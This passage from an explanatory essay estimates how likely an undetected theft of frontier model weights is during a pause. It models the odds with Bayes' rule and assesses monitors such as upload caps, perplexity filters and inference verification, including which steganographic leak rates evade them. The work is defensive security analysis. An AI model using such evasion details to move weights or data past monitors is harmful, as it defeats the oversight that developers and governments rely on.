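If each of these thefts had happened on the first day of a two-year pause, four would have been discovered before the pause ended: Nunn May's, Ding's, the theft from the personnel office, and Vault 7. If the partners had only six months to notice a theft, only Nunn May's would have been discovered in time.

The cases don't show that half of all thefts stay hidden for two years, because they were chosen for their fame and reliable dates, not at random. They exclude thefts that nobody ever discovered, which makes the typical interval before discovery look too short. They also exclude most attempts that guards or software stopped within hours, since these rarely become famous, which makes the interval look too long. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Calculating a rate would require a list of all thefts, including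 the undiscovered ones, and no such list can exist. The cases do show that thefts have gone undiscovered for several years at organisations that took secrecy seriously and had a great deal to lose.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a secret theft of a leading closed model's weights. The closest cases are the Meta and Mistral leaks, which were public. The American agencies' accusations of September 2026 concerned distillation, and the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Developers can see the questions used for distillation because these come through their own services, so catching distillation does not show that they would catch a theft of weights.

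The absence of known thefts is probably some evidence that no one has stolen a frontier model to embarrass its maker or demand a ransom, because such a group would have had to reveal itself by now. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence services, which benefit from keeping a theft secret.

Developers also can't show that their defences would have kept such services out. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals but not capable states. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below SL3. This isn't evidence of a theft, since a company can be vulnerable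 for years without being robbed, but it means that strong defences are not a good explanation for why nobody has heard of one.

A developer might also know about a theft and not disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology, though not from the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of it from *The New York Times* more than a year later. The Californian broadcaster KQED made a similar point about AI systems that escape the environments meant to contain them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed such failures, but no law in force requires developers to make them public, so others may have had them too.

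In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights from AI companies. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 but named no incident, so this is an informed guess. Ladish also argued that most attacks by states are never detected, because leaked National Security Agency records list many targets and most of them have never been publicly identified as victims. The leak is good evidence that the public record leaves out most of what states do. It doesn't quite show that most attacks go undetected, since some of the listed attacks may have failed and some victims may have found out and said nothing.

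The Soviet atomic spies are a useful test of whether a lack of known thefts is good evidence that none occurred. In the summer of 1949, four years after the war, no Soviet spy at Los Alamos had been publicly identified. Historians now count at least four. The fourth, an engineer named Oscar Seborer, was not identified in print until 2019.

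## If no theft has been noticed, how likely is it that one has happened?

When participants in a pause have heard of no theft, either nobody has stolen the weights or a thief has them and nobody has found out. Participants can't observe which is true, but they can estimate the chances. Nobody seems to have published this calculation for model weights, so its results depend on three assumed numbers:

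- λ (lambda) is the rate of theft. If λ is 0.1 a year, the chance of a theft in any one year is a little under 10%.
- p is the never-discovered share of thefts.
- μ (mu) is the rate at which victims discover the other thefts. If μ is 2 a year, discovery takes six months on average.

### Deriving the formula

If thefts happen at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance that nobody has stolen the weights after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. With λ at 0.1, that chance is 90% after one year and 61% after five. The chance of a theft within five years is therefore 39%, before taking into account that there has been no alarm.

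A theft can be unknown at time t because the victim will never discover it. The chance that a theft has happened by then is 1 − e^(−λt), and a share p of thefts are never discovered, so the chance that one has happened and will never be discovered is p(1 − e^(−λt)).

A theft can also be unknown because the victim hasn't discovered it yet. The first theft has probability density λe^(−λs) at time s, and the chance that the victim is still unaware of it at a later time t is e^(−μ(t−s)). Integrating the product over s from 0 to t gives λ/(μ−λ) × (e^(−λt) − e^(−μt)). This applies only to the share 1 − p of thefts that victims eventually discover.

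The total chance of a theft that is still unknown, called A, is the sum:

A = p(1 − e^(−λt)) + (1 − p) × λ/(μ−λ) × (e^(−λt) − e^(−μt))

But A is not yet what participants want to know, because it includes no information about the silence. Participants hear nothing in two situations: there has been no theft, which has the chance e^(−λt), or there has been an unknown one, which has the chance A. Given silence, the chance Q that a thief already has the weights is the second as a share of both:

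Q = A / (A + e^(−λt))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The calculation excludes thefts that victims have discovered, because it assumes that no theft has been noticed. The formula does not account for false alarms and covers only the first theft.

### What five or ten years of silence are worth

The median dwell time for espionage is 122 days, or 0.334 years. If victims discover thefts at a constant rate μ, half are known after 0.693/μ years, so μ is about 2.07 per year. This is a high estimate, since a victim can discover an intruder without learning what the intruder took.

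If 1,000 pauses each ran for five years, with λ at 0.1 and p at 0.3, the weights would be stolen in about 393 of them and not in the other 607. The victims would never discover 118 of the thefts. Of the remaining 275, they would have discovered all but 22 by the end of the five years. Participants would therefore have heard of no theft in 747 pauses (607 + 118 + 22). In 140 of those, a thief would have the weights, so Q is 19%.

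| Years | Chance of a theft, ignoring the silence | Q if p = 0 | Q if p = 0.3 | Q if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| 2 | 18% | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 5 | 39% | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| 10 | 63% | 5% | 36% | 47% |

Silence is evidence against a theft in every row, since Q is always below the chance of a theft ignoring the silence. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on p. If victims eventually discover every theft, Q levels off at λ/μ, which is 4.8% here, however long the hold lasts. Any theft from the early years would have been discovered by now, so participants only have to worry about the last few months. If victims never discover some thefts, those thefts accumulate and Q keeps rising towards 100%. With p at 0.5, it is more likely than not that a theft has happened after about 11 years of silence.

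For the first few years there is a convenient approximation:

Q ≈ (1 − p) × λ/μ + pλt

With p at 0.3, this is 3.4% for thefts still awaiting discovery, plus 3 percentage points for every year of the hold. The yearly increase adds only 3 to 6 points over a pause of a year or two, which is roughly the extra time Amodei hoped to gain, but it adds 30 points over ten years.

The approximation also shows that faster discovery does little to lower Q unless p is also low. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the fast-progress scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) assumes that the US government would learn of a Chinese theft of weights within a month. If discovery took a month on average, Q would stay below 1% with p at 0, but with p at 0.3 it would still be 17% after five years, compared with 19% at the slower rate. Even if victims noticed every discoverable theft immediately, Q would be 16%.

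Slower discovery matters more, and most of the insider thefts in the historical cases took far longer than 122 days to discover. If the median time to discovery were two years, Q after five years would be 22% with p at 0 and 28% with p at 0.3. With p at 0, Q would still level off, but at 29%.

### Why the record cannot supply p

A developer can't estimate p from a list of known thefts, however long, or from Mandiant's medians.

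Suppose that companies like the frontier developers discover one theft for every 20 company-years. If they discover every theft, λ is 0.05. If they miss half, λ is 0.1, and if they miss nine in ten, it is 0.5. The list of discovered thefts would look the same in all three cases, with the same number of thefts and the same delays. But for a company that had noticed no theft in five years, Q would be 2% in the first case, 26% in the second and 91% in the third. From the record, we can estimate only the product λ(1 − p), which is the rate of thefts that victims discover.

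The way around this is to get a list of thefts from the thieves. Researchers at RAND once did something similar for zero-days, software flaws unknown to the software's maker. They studied about 200 flaws, including some known only privately. According to Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*, 40% of them were still not public, and about a quarter would stay undiscovered for an average of 9.5 years. Those percentages are not an estimate of p for thefts, and researchers could calculate them only because someone who knew about the secret flaws gave them access. For stolen weights, an intelligence service would have the equivalent list.

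A developer can also hire testers to stage a theft and see whether its security staff notice. This measures detection directly, but only for thieves about as skilled as the testers, and the thieves who matter most for p are more skilled.

It's therefore more honest to treat p as a judgement. A value of 0 is hard to defend given the atomic spies and the CIA's admission about Vault 7. Somebody who says "we would have known by now" is claiming that p is close to 0, usually without giving a reason. For a pause, p should also include thefts that are discovered only after the pause ends. Koval's espionage became public after 60 years, which was too late for anyone who had to act in the meantime.

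### Where the theft rate comes from

The value of λ is also uncertain, though there is slightly more evidence about it. RAND's levels don't provide a value, and neither does *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5. It compares a top-priority state operation to 1,000 leading experts working for years with up to $1 billion, but doesn't estimate the probability that the defence would hold.

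A commenter on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* defined "state-proof" security as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years, and thought this roughly matched SL5. If that chance is e^(−2λ), λ is between about 0.05 and 0.11. The example above uses a value near the upper end of this range.

This is one person's definition of a goal, and nobody has measured a system that meets it. Another commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that it was unreasonable to expect to protect "a file that's in use" from such an effort for two years. During a hold, a developer may be able to switch the model off, which would weaken this objection. The definition covers only one state's effort. If two states try independently, each at a rate of 0.1, the total rate is 0.2. With p at 0.3, that raises Q after five years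 from 19% to 37%.

Dean's definition leads to a wider range. *Security Forecast* defines the highest level of weight security as a 95% chance of defeating a top-priority attempt to steal the weights in under two months. With one such attempt a year, λ is about 0.05. If attempts follow each other without a break and each has the same chance of success, λ is 0.31, and Q after five years is 55%. So two developers with identical defences could face very different risks, depending on how often somebody tries to steal their weights.

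The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic placed both companies well below SL5. Dean cites anonymous workshop polls in which security professionals strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Their work may incline them to expect theft, but their forecast is hard to reconcile with a λ of 0.05.

Better security lowers λ, but it may also raise p, because the clumsiest thieves are the easiest both to stop and to discover. Suppose λ is 0.2 and p is 0.3, so there is an average of 0.06 never-discovered thefts and 0.14 discoverable ones a year. The developer then halves λ to 0.1 by improving its defences, but prevents only thefts that it would have discovered. The rate of never-discovered thefts stays at 0.06, so p rises to 0.6. After five years with no noticed theft, Q is 29%. That is lower than the 37% without the improvement, but much higher than the 19%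 the developer would calculate if it assumed that p had not changed.

### A thief may already have the weights when the pause begins

So far t has started on the first day of the pause, but the model usually exists before then, on machines that many people need to use. Dean's estimate for the leading American companies in late 2024 assumed that about 1,000 employees at each could interact with the weights in their daily work.

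The weights are probably also less secure before a pause than during it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its panels worried that many AI companies still had security more like that of universities or start-ups, leaving them open to "undetected compromise". The task force behind the SL5 draft hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. If a pause began in 2027, the held weights would already have spent months or years under weaker protection.

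If the rates were the same before the pause, participants could count t from the day the model was finished. If theft was easier before the pause, they need to calculate the two periods separately and add the results. For example, a developer might finish a model a year before the pause, with λ at 0.3 for that year until better security cuts it to 0.1, while p stays at 0.3 and μ at 2.07.

Q is already 17% on the first day of the pause. It falls to just under 16% after six months, because some of the earlier thefts would have been discovered by then, and then rises to 29% after five years. That is ten points higher than if the weights had been safe until the pause began. A careful search for old intrusions at the start could lower the initial figure, though how much depends on what the search can find. Extra guards could not lower it, because the thief would already have the files.

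### Silent failures in machines

Engineers have the same problem with equipment that stands idle until an emergency. A backup generator can break in March without anyone knowing until the power fails in May or someone tests it in June. Lundteigen and Rausand, in their lecture material on safety systems, call this "unknown unavailability" and distinguish it from the known kind, when the operator knows the equipment is out of service.

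Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives that such a device is broken for a fraction of about λτ/2 of the time, where λ is the fault rate and τ is the interval between tests. A fault is equally likely at any point between two tests, so a device that fails stays broken for half the interval on average. In Golay's example, a device that fails once in 10,000 hours on average and is tested every 1,000 hours is broken about 5% of the time.

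By the same reasoning, a yearly search that found every theft would keep average doubt during a pause at about 5% when λ is 0.1. Golay also considers a device under continuous monitoring, with repair at rate μ. The chance that it is out of order levels off at λ/(λ+μ), which with the numbers used for the pause would be 4.6%, very close to the 4.8% for p = 0. (The small difference arises because a repaired device goes back into service, whereas a pause with a known theft no longer counts as silent.)

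The never-discovered share has an equivalent as well. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide faults into those a routine test can reveal and those it can't. The latter may stay hidden for the whole life of the system, unless an emergency exposes them or a complete overhaul renews the equipment. Let c be the share that the test can reveal and T the time between overhauls. The average unavailability is then about

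cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

One of their examples assumes an overhaul every ten years and yearly tests that reveal 80% of faults. At one failure per million hours, the formula gives an average unavailability of 1.2%, and 71% of that comes from the 20% of faults that the tests miss. Testing twice as often would barely reduce that part, just as a faster alarm would do little about thefts that never trigger it.

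Golay adds a separate term for faults already present when the device goes into service, which are much like a theft before the pause. In another worked example, which also counts time lost to testing and repair, a 2% chance of such a fault raises average unavailability from about 7% to 8.7%.

The comparison with a generator holds only until somebody finds the problem. Once an engineer repairs a broken generator, doubt about whether it works falls back to almost nothing, but a developer who discovers a theft can't get the copy back, so Q rises to 100% and stays there. Regular searches during a pause are useful only because partners can respond when a theft is discovered.

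A thief, unlike a faulty generator, may also try to avoid inspection. Engineers can assume that faults arrive at random between tests, but a thief who knows the schedule can steal the weights the day after a search and have the whole interval to remove the traces. A thief who chooses a route that the search doesn't cover also raises p.

### Can anyone trust invented rates?

The values of λ and p are largely made up, because there is no large set of similar coordinated pauses from which to measure them. Engineers can measure failure rates because they have many similar devices. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a component that would run for about 56 years, on average, before a yearly test found a failure. An operator with 25 of these components can expect to find a failure about every two years, and so soon has data.

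An estimate such as Q = 19% is not precise enough for a government to act on the last digit. But the conclusion that doubt levels off when p is 0 and keeps growing otherwise does not depend on the particular values. Participants can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose numbers. If they continue a pause for ten years because they have heard nothing, they are acting as though λ or p is small, and it's better to debate that assumption openly. How much doubt should end a pause is a separate question that depends on the pause's drawbacks and the partners' alternatives.

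The complaint that real rates change over time is also correct. Announcing a pause would make the held weights more attractive, so attempts might peak in the first year. Attackers' tools and developers' defences may also improve. None of this affects the hidden part of Q much, because that part depends only on the total chance of theft so far. If this total is 39% and p is 0.3, Q is at least 16%, whether the risk was spread evenly over five years or fell entirely in the first month. Timing matters only for thefts that victims would eventually discover, which would be known by now if all the risk came early but not if it came last week.

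Changes in the discovery rate are a bigger problem. The formula assumes that a victim is as likely to discover a theft in its fourth year as in its first month, but evidence disappears over time. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for only 90, so the record of how the intruder got in is gone before anyone looks. If the victim doesn't discover the theft in the first few weeks, it may never do so. In that case p can change after the day of the theft, and it depends partly on how long the developer keeps its records.

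The formula is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only the first theft. A developer robbed once could well be robbed again, and each later theft is another chance to notice that something is wrong. If thefts keep occurring at rate λ and victims discover each one independently of the others, then when p is 0.3, Q is 17% after five years instead of 19%, and 28% after ten instead of 36%. The reduction is smaller if the later thieves are as skilled as the first, or if they are the same people using the same route.

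Silence is also weak evidence that λ was low to begin with. Suppose participants initially think λ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2, with p at 0.3. After five years without an alarm, the probability of the lower rate rises only from 50% to 59%, because a developer with the higher rate would also go five years without an alarm more than half the time.

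## What can monitoring catch while weights are being taken?

A long period with no discovered thefts is reassuring only if few thefts would go undiscovered forever. Developers can try to reduce the share of thefts that are never discovered with intrusion detection, which is continuous monitoring meant to raise an alarm during an attack or theft. An alarm at that stage is more useful than any later discovery because the developer may be able to stop the theft halfway, and half a model is probably worth much less than half as much as a whole one.

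### Signatures, unusual behaviour and decoys

The simplest kind of monitoring compares activity on a network with a list of known attacks. Once investigators have studied some malicious software, other organisations can scan for its signature, a pattern that identifies it, such as a string of bytes. As long as somebody keeps the list up to date, this works well against criminals who use the same tools on many victims, but it doesn't detect a new tool, which an intelligence service that wants a frontier model can afford to build.

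A developer can catch some new attacks by looking for unusual activity. Software builds a statistical model of ordinary activity, such as which employees open which files and how much data each machine sends, and flags whatever does not fit. LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* explains that this can also flag legitimate activity if it is new. This makes the method harder to use at AI developers, which often change how they work and routinely move very large files between their own machines. It should be easier during a hold, because if nobody has a reason to open the held weights for months at a time, any attempt to open them is unusual.

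It is hard to tell how well this kind of monitoring works. The American standards agency NIST (2003) described measuring its coverage by working out which known attacks it could detect. But developers mainly want it to detect unknown attacks, and a good score on known attacks is only indirect evidence that it can.

Decoys can detect intruders without a model of normal behaviour. The developer plants fake files, accounts or passwords that no employee needs for any real task, and using one sets off an alarm. Few innocent people will ever use one, so an alarm is probably genuine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has run trials of decoys with 121 organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organisations preferred not to advertise that they use decoys, yet there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know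 a company has them. A developer in a pause might therefore benefit from announcing that it has decoys while keeping their locations secret.

An untouched decoy is only weak evidence that no one is stealing the weights, though, because a thief who already knows where they are doesn't need to search for them. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* warned that decoys could give their owners a false sense of security.

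How much a developer can detect depends on how the thief copies the weights:

| Method | Large, fast copy over the network | Slow copy over months | Insider's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signatures | Detects the break-in if the thief's tools are known | Detects the break-in if the thief's tools are known | Little to detect, since an insider needs no malicious software |
| Departures from normal behaviour | Probably detects it, unless transfers of that size are routine | May find nothing unusual on any single day | Detects it only if it differs from the insider's usual work |
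| Limits on outgoing data | Delay it, perhaps long enough for someone to respond | Little effect if the copy stays below the limit | No effect if the files leave by another route |
| Decoys | Detect a thief who searches and picks the wrong file | Detect a thief who searches and picks the wrong file | Little use against someone who knows which files are real |

These entries follow from how the methods work, and nobody seems to have tested all of them against thefts of weights. The insider column is the weakest, which is worrying because most of the best-documented thefts of secrets involved people with legitimate access. Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions is a partial remedy, and Anthropic lists this two-party authorisation among its ASL-3 measures. It stops an employee from acting alone, but two people can collude, and a spy may find a colleague who approves requests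 without reading them. The version of Anthropic's policy quoted in the post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* covered only basic insider risk and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", who would be the most worrying insiders during a pause.

### Limits on outgoing data

Developers can also slow the copying. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, suggested capping the total data that the machines running a model can send out. A cap protects weights better than most secrets because weights are so large. A person's emails or a company's source code would fit under almost any cap that still let the service work, but a file of several terabytes might not, even if the thief completely controlled the machines. A cap is also relatively simple to enforce. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures include controls of this kind.

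A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than what customers need. In *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg (2026) estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap set at the level of normal traffic would therefore delay a thief by only about a day. A commenter objected that a thief using the whole cap would make every customer's request fail for 24 hours, which somebody would surely notice. Rinberg agreed. A thief who takes more data each day is more likely to attract attention, and the cap mainly gives defenders some time to respond.

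A developer can lower the cap by compressing customers' text. Rinberg and co-authors found that language models adapted to particular subjects could compress typical chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size. If all traffic compressed that well, the worst case would be ten days instead of one.

The same arithmetic applies to any scheme of this sort:

days to copy = size of the weights / (daily traffic × share the thief can use unnoticed)

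Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed having a small language model read outgoing text and flag anything that did not resemble ordinary language, as raw weights would not. If 1 GB a day still left unfiltered, 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to copy. Many false alarms would also be tolerable, because if 100 MB of flagged text were let out each day, a thief who used all of it would need 20,000 days to copy the weights.

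Karvonen described the aim as making it almost impossible to take the weights "before the model is deprecated", assuming perfect physical security at the data centre. At 1 GB a day, leaking the whole model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, which is ample for a commercial product. But over a five-year pause, the same leak would add up to 1.8 TB, or nine-tenths of the model. A limit that a developer chose to cover a model's commercial life may therefore leave almost no margin in a long pause.

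### Recomputing the model's answers

A filter that looks for strange text will miss data disguised as normal text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an attack in which a thief controls the machine that serves a model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers for an outside accomplice to collect. Their defence, inference verification, recomputes the model's answers on a trusted machine to check that the serving machine did not alter them.

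A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a program called a sampler picks one using random numbers. A starting value called a seed determines all of these numbers, so a second machine with the same weights, question and seed should pick the same tokens. The developer logs every question, answer and seed, and a trusted machine recomputes a random selection of the answers. If an answer contains a token that the model should not have picked, either someone has interfered or something is broken.

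The trusted machine can check every position in a finished answer in one pass, without generating the answer again. For short texts, this is roughly three to five times as efficient as generating them. The machine also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Two machines that run the same model correctly sometimes produce different tokens. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, this could happen at about 2% of tokens. The checker has to allow these mismatches, so a thief can hide a small amount of data in them. If the checker accepts only one token at 98% of positions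 and either of two tokens at the other 2%, each token carries at most 0.02 bits of hidden data on average, compared with about 16 bits if the thief could choose any token in the vocabulary.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They did not try to guess what a thief would do. At each position they counted the tokens that the checker would accept and calculated the most information that anyone could convey by choosing among them. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry, which means a leak at least 200 times slower. By their estimate, a 1 TB model leaking through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about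 one. (The paper writes "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits, but the sum only works with gigabytes.)

The paper is inconsistent about how many false alarms this would cause. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. The results section plots a curve of possible trade-offs but doesn't identify which point corresponds to the 200-day estimate, so it doesn't settle which rate is right.

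The rate applies to each token. At four bytes per token, 1,000 GB of text is about 250 billion tokens, so a developer that checked all of them would flag 2.5 billion harmless tokens a day at the higher rate and 25 million at the lower. No security team could investigate that many, so the developer needs a rule for combining many flags into one alarm. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left that rule to whoever uses the method.

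The 200-day estimate also assumes that the thief cannot tamper with the trusted machine, the logs or the seeds, cannot predict which answers the machine will check, and has no other way to get data out. If those assumptions hold, the developer can block suspicious answers as well as raise an alarm, by holding back each answer until the trusted machine has approved it.

### Slow leaks during a hold

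Rinberg and colleagues remark that if a leak takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be valuable by the time the copy is complete. That assumes newer models will overtake the stolen one, which a pause largely prevents. If copying the weights took 200 days, a thief who started on the first day of a five-year pause could use the complete model for more than four years before the pause ended. In a two-year pause, the thief would still have nearly a year and a half.

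But a held model should not have 1,000 GB of traffic a day. The 200 days depend on the size of the model and on how much text it produces, and both vary a lot. A commenter on Rinberg's 2026 post estimated that each data centre sends out between 1 and 10 TB of text a day and that models are also between 1 and 10 TB. If 0.5% of the traffic can carry hidden data, the formula gives:

| Size of the weights | Daily traffic | Time to copy |
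|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 10,000 GB | 20 days |
| 1 TB | 1,000 GB | 200 days |
| 10 TB | 1,000 GB | 5½ years |
| 1 TB | 10 GB | 55 years |

The last row could describe a model that only a few safety researchers and outside evaluators use during a pause. A developer can cut traffic by 99% by not serving customers, which makes the leak take a hundred times as long. It could also keep the model offline altogether. The extra time disappears if the developer uses the held model for large amounts of internal work, since AI agents that write code all day can produce a great deal of text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves may be able to compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, which would divide every time in the table by the same factor.

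Slowing a leak also gives other monitoring more time to detect it. If the rest of a developer's security has a 1% chance each day of noticing the leak, a thief who needs one day has a 99% chance of finishing unnoticed, while a thief who needs 200 days has only a 13% chance. This is the best argument for limits on outgoing data, and it applies whether or not a pause is in effect. But it assumes that each day brings a new chance of discovery. If nothing monitors the route the thief is using, slowing the leak does not make discovery more likely.

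### Why false alarms add up

Any monitor will sometimes raise an alarm when no theft has happened, and the number of false alarms grows the longer a hold lasts. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has about a 97% chance of raising at least one in a year (1 − 0.99^365), and the developer should expect about 18 over five years. If five developers take part in the pause and each runs such a monitor, they should expect about 18 a year between them.

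Nearly all the alarms would be false. With a theft rate of 0.1 a year, a monitor that caught every theft would raise about one true alarm in ten years and 37 false ones, so any given alarm would have less than a 3% chance of being real. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may not look very hard at the next one. In a pause, the developer also faces an awkward choice about whether to tell its partners about each alarm.

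The developer can make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence for each alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in five years at 1%, the daily chance would have to be about 1 in 180,000. A monitor that strict could still catch a thief who takes all the weights in one night, but it would miss a slow leak because each day's evidence would be too weak. The developer also cannot rely on the false-alarm rate a vendor advertises. NIST defines the false-alarm rate for a given environment and time frame, and a few weeks in a test laboratory are a poor guide to five years in a working data centre.

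### A test that accumulates evidence

Many weak signs of theft can add up to strong evidence if the monitor combines them instead of judging each day or each answer separately. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) introduces a test for inference verification that keeps a running score. Each suspicious answer increases the score, and the monitor raises an alarm only when the score passes a fixed threshold.

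The test begins with calibration. While the serving machine is known to be honest, the developer measures how often its answers contain a token that differs from the recomputed one. Most harmless mismatches occur where two tokens were almost tied, so a mismatch where the right token was well ahead is more suspicious. The test therefore keeps seven scores, each of which counts only mismatches above a certain margin. Every score starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

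new score = old score × (1 + b × (A − q))

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that counts towards that score, and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious upper estimate of how often harmless answers contain one. The number b works like the size of a bet that something is wrong. The monitor fixes b before each answer arrives, using only earlier answers. It sets b to zero unless mismatches seem more frequent than q, and never sets it above 0.5/q, so no single answer can reduce the score by more than half.

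For example, suppose q is 0.1 and b is at its maximum of 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If a tenth of answers have mismatches, as q allows, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. But if a thief's changes raise that share to half, the score typically grows by about 66% with each answer and passes 200 after about 11 answers.

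The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. This threshold limits false alarms for the same reason that a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair or unfavourable bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching $200. If the chance were higher, a gambler who went home on reaching $200 would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with such bets. On harmless traffic the averaged score behaves like the gambler's money, so its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that the calibration set q too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

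The researchers tried the test on four open models, using 250 harmless answers from each for calibration. They then drew 1,000 random streams of 250 answers for each kind of attack, and the same number of harmless streams. The less informed attacker controlled the serving machine but did not know the seed. The test caught this attacker in every stream on all four models and raised no false alarms. Detection took a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model.

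The better-informed attacker knew the seed and could make the changes look more like ordinary noise. The test had mixed results against this attacker. The table gives the share of streams in which the test raised an alarm within 250 answers, along with the speed of the leak in bits per token.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle leak | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007 bits) | 46% (0.018 bits) | 100% (0.036 bits) |
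| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010 bits) | 100% (0.026 bits) | 100% (0.047 bits) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010 bits) | 0% (0.024 bits) | 2% (0.046 bits) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007 bits) | 0% (0.017 bits) | 0% (0.030 bits) |

The test did badly on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B because honest machines running these models disagree more often, even when one token scored well above the others. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that small rounding differences change which parameters the model uses, but four models are too few to establish this.

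They also tested a version of the earlier rule, which sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had not said when to raise an alarm, so this version raised one at the first dangerous token. It flagged 98 to 100% of the harmless streams and never caught the less informed attacker. This is a harsh reading of the earlier method, because a developer could wait for several dangerous tokens before raising an alarm. Waiting would still have missed the less informed attacker, whose changes the rule classed as only suspicious.

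A service that sends out 1,000 GB a day at 2 kB per answer sends 500 million answers a day, so 250 answers is a very short stream. A leak that the test misses in the first 250 answers might still trigger it within seconds, but only if the leak causes mismatches more often than q. Otherwise the score does not tend to grow, and even years of monitoring add nothing.

More calibration data would help detect smaller leaks. The method used only 125 of the 250 calibration answers to estimate q, so few that it has to put q at 5.6% even for a kind of mismatch that never occurred among them. With 100,000 answers, it could put q below 0.01% and detect far smaller leaks. More data would not help much where harmless mismatches really are common.

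The fastest leak that the test missed completely, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, carried 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, with 1,000 GB of traffic a day, copying 1 TB of weights would take nearly three years. A company that replaces its models every few months could ignore such a leak, but in a five-year pause the thief would finish about two years before the end. The test offers even less protection to small secrets such as encryption keys, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge.

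Real services may be somewhat safer than the experiment suggests. Both attackers relied on an accomplice who received the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens along with the text. Anthropic's interface does not provide these probabilities. Withholding them would have blocked the attacks in the experiment, but it would not block every attack of this kind.

### Recalibration and the other routes

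The 1% guarantee holds only while the model, hardware, software and kinds of questions stay as they were during calibration. Over several years, chips will fail, engineers will install security updates, and evaluators will start asking about different things. After each change the developer may have to calibrate again, and each new test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. With monthly recalibration, a five-year hold would involve 60 tests and up to a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

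Dividing a single 1% allowance among the 60 tests would solve that problem with fairly small drawbacks. The alarm threshold would rise from 200 to 12,000, but because the score grows by multiplication, a steady leak would take less than twice as long to reach it. Each calibration would also need more harmless answers, or q would become looser.

It is harder to be sure that the machine is uncompromised during calibration. If a thief already controls it, the test will treat its altered answers as normal and may never raise an alarm. The developer would first have to search for traces of earlier intrusions, and could miss some. Frequent recalibration increases this risk, because any new calibration could accept a leak as normal.

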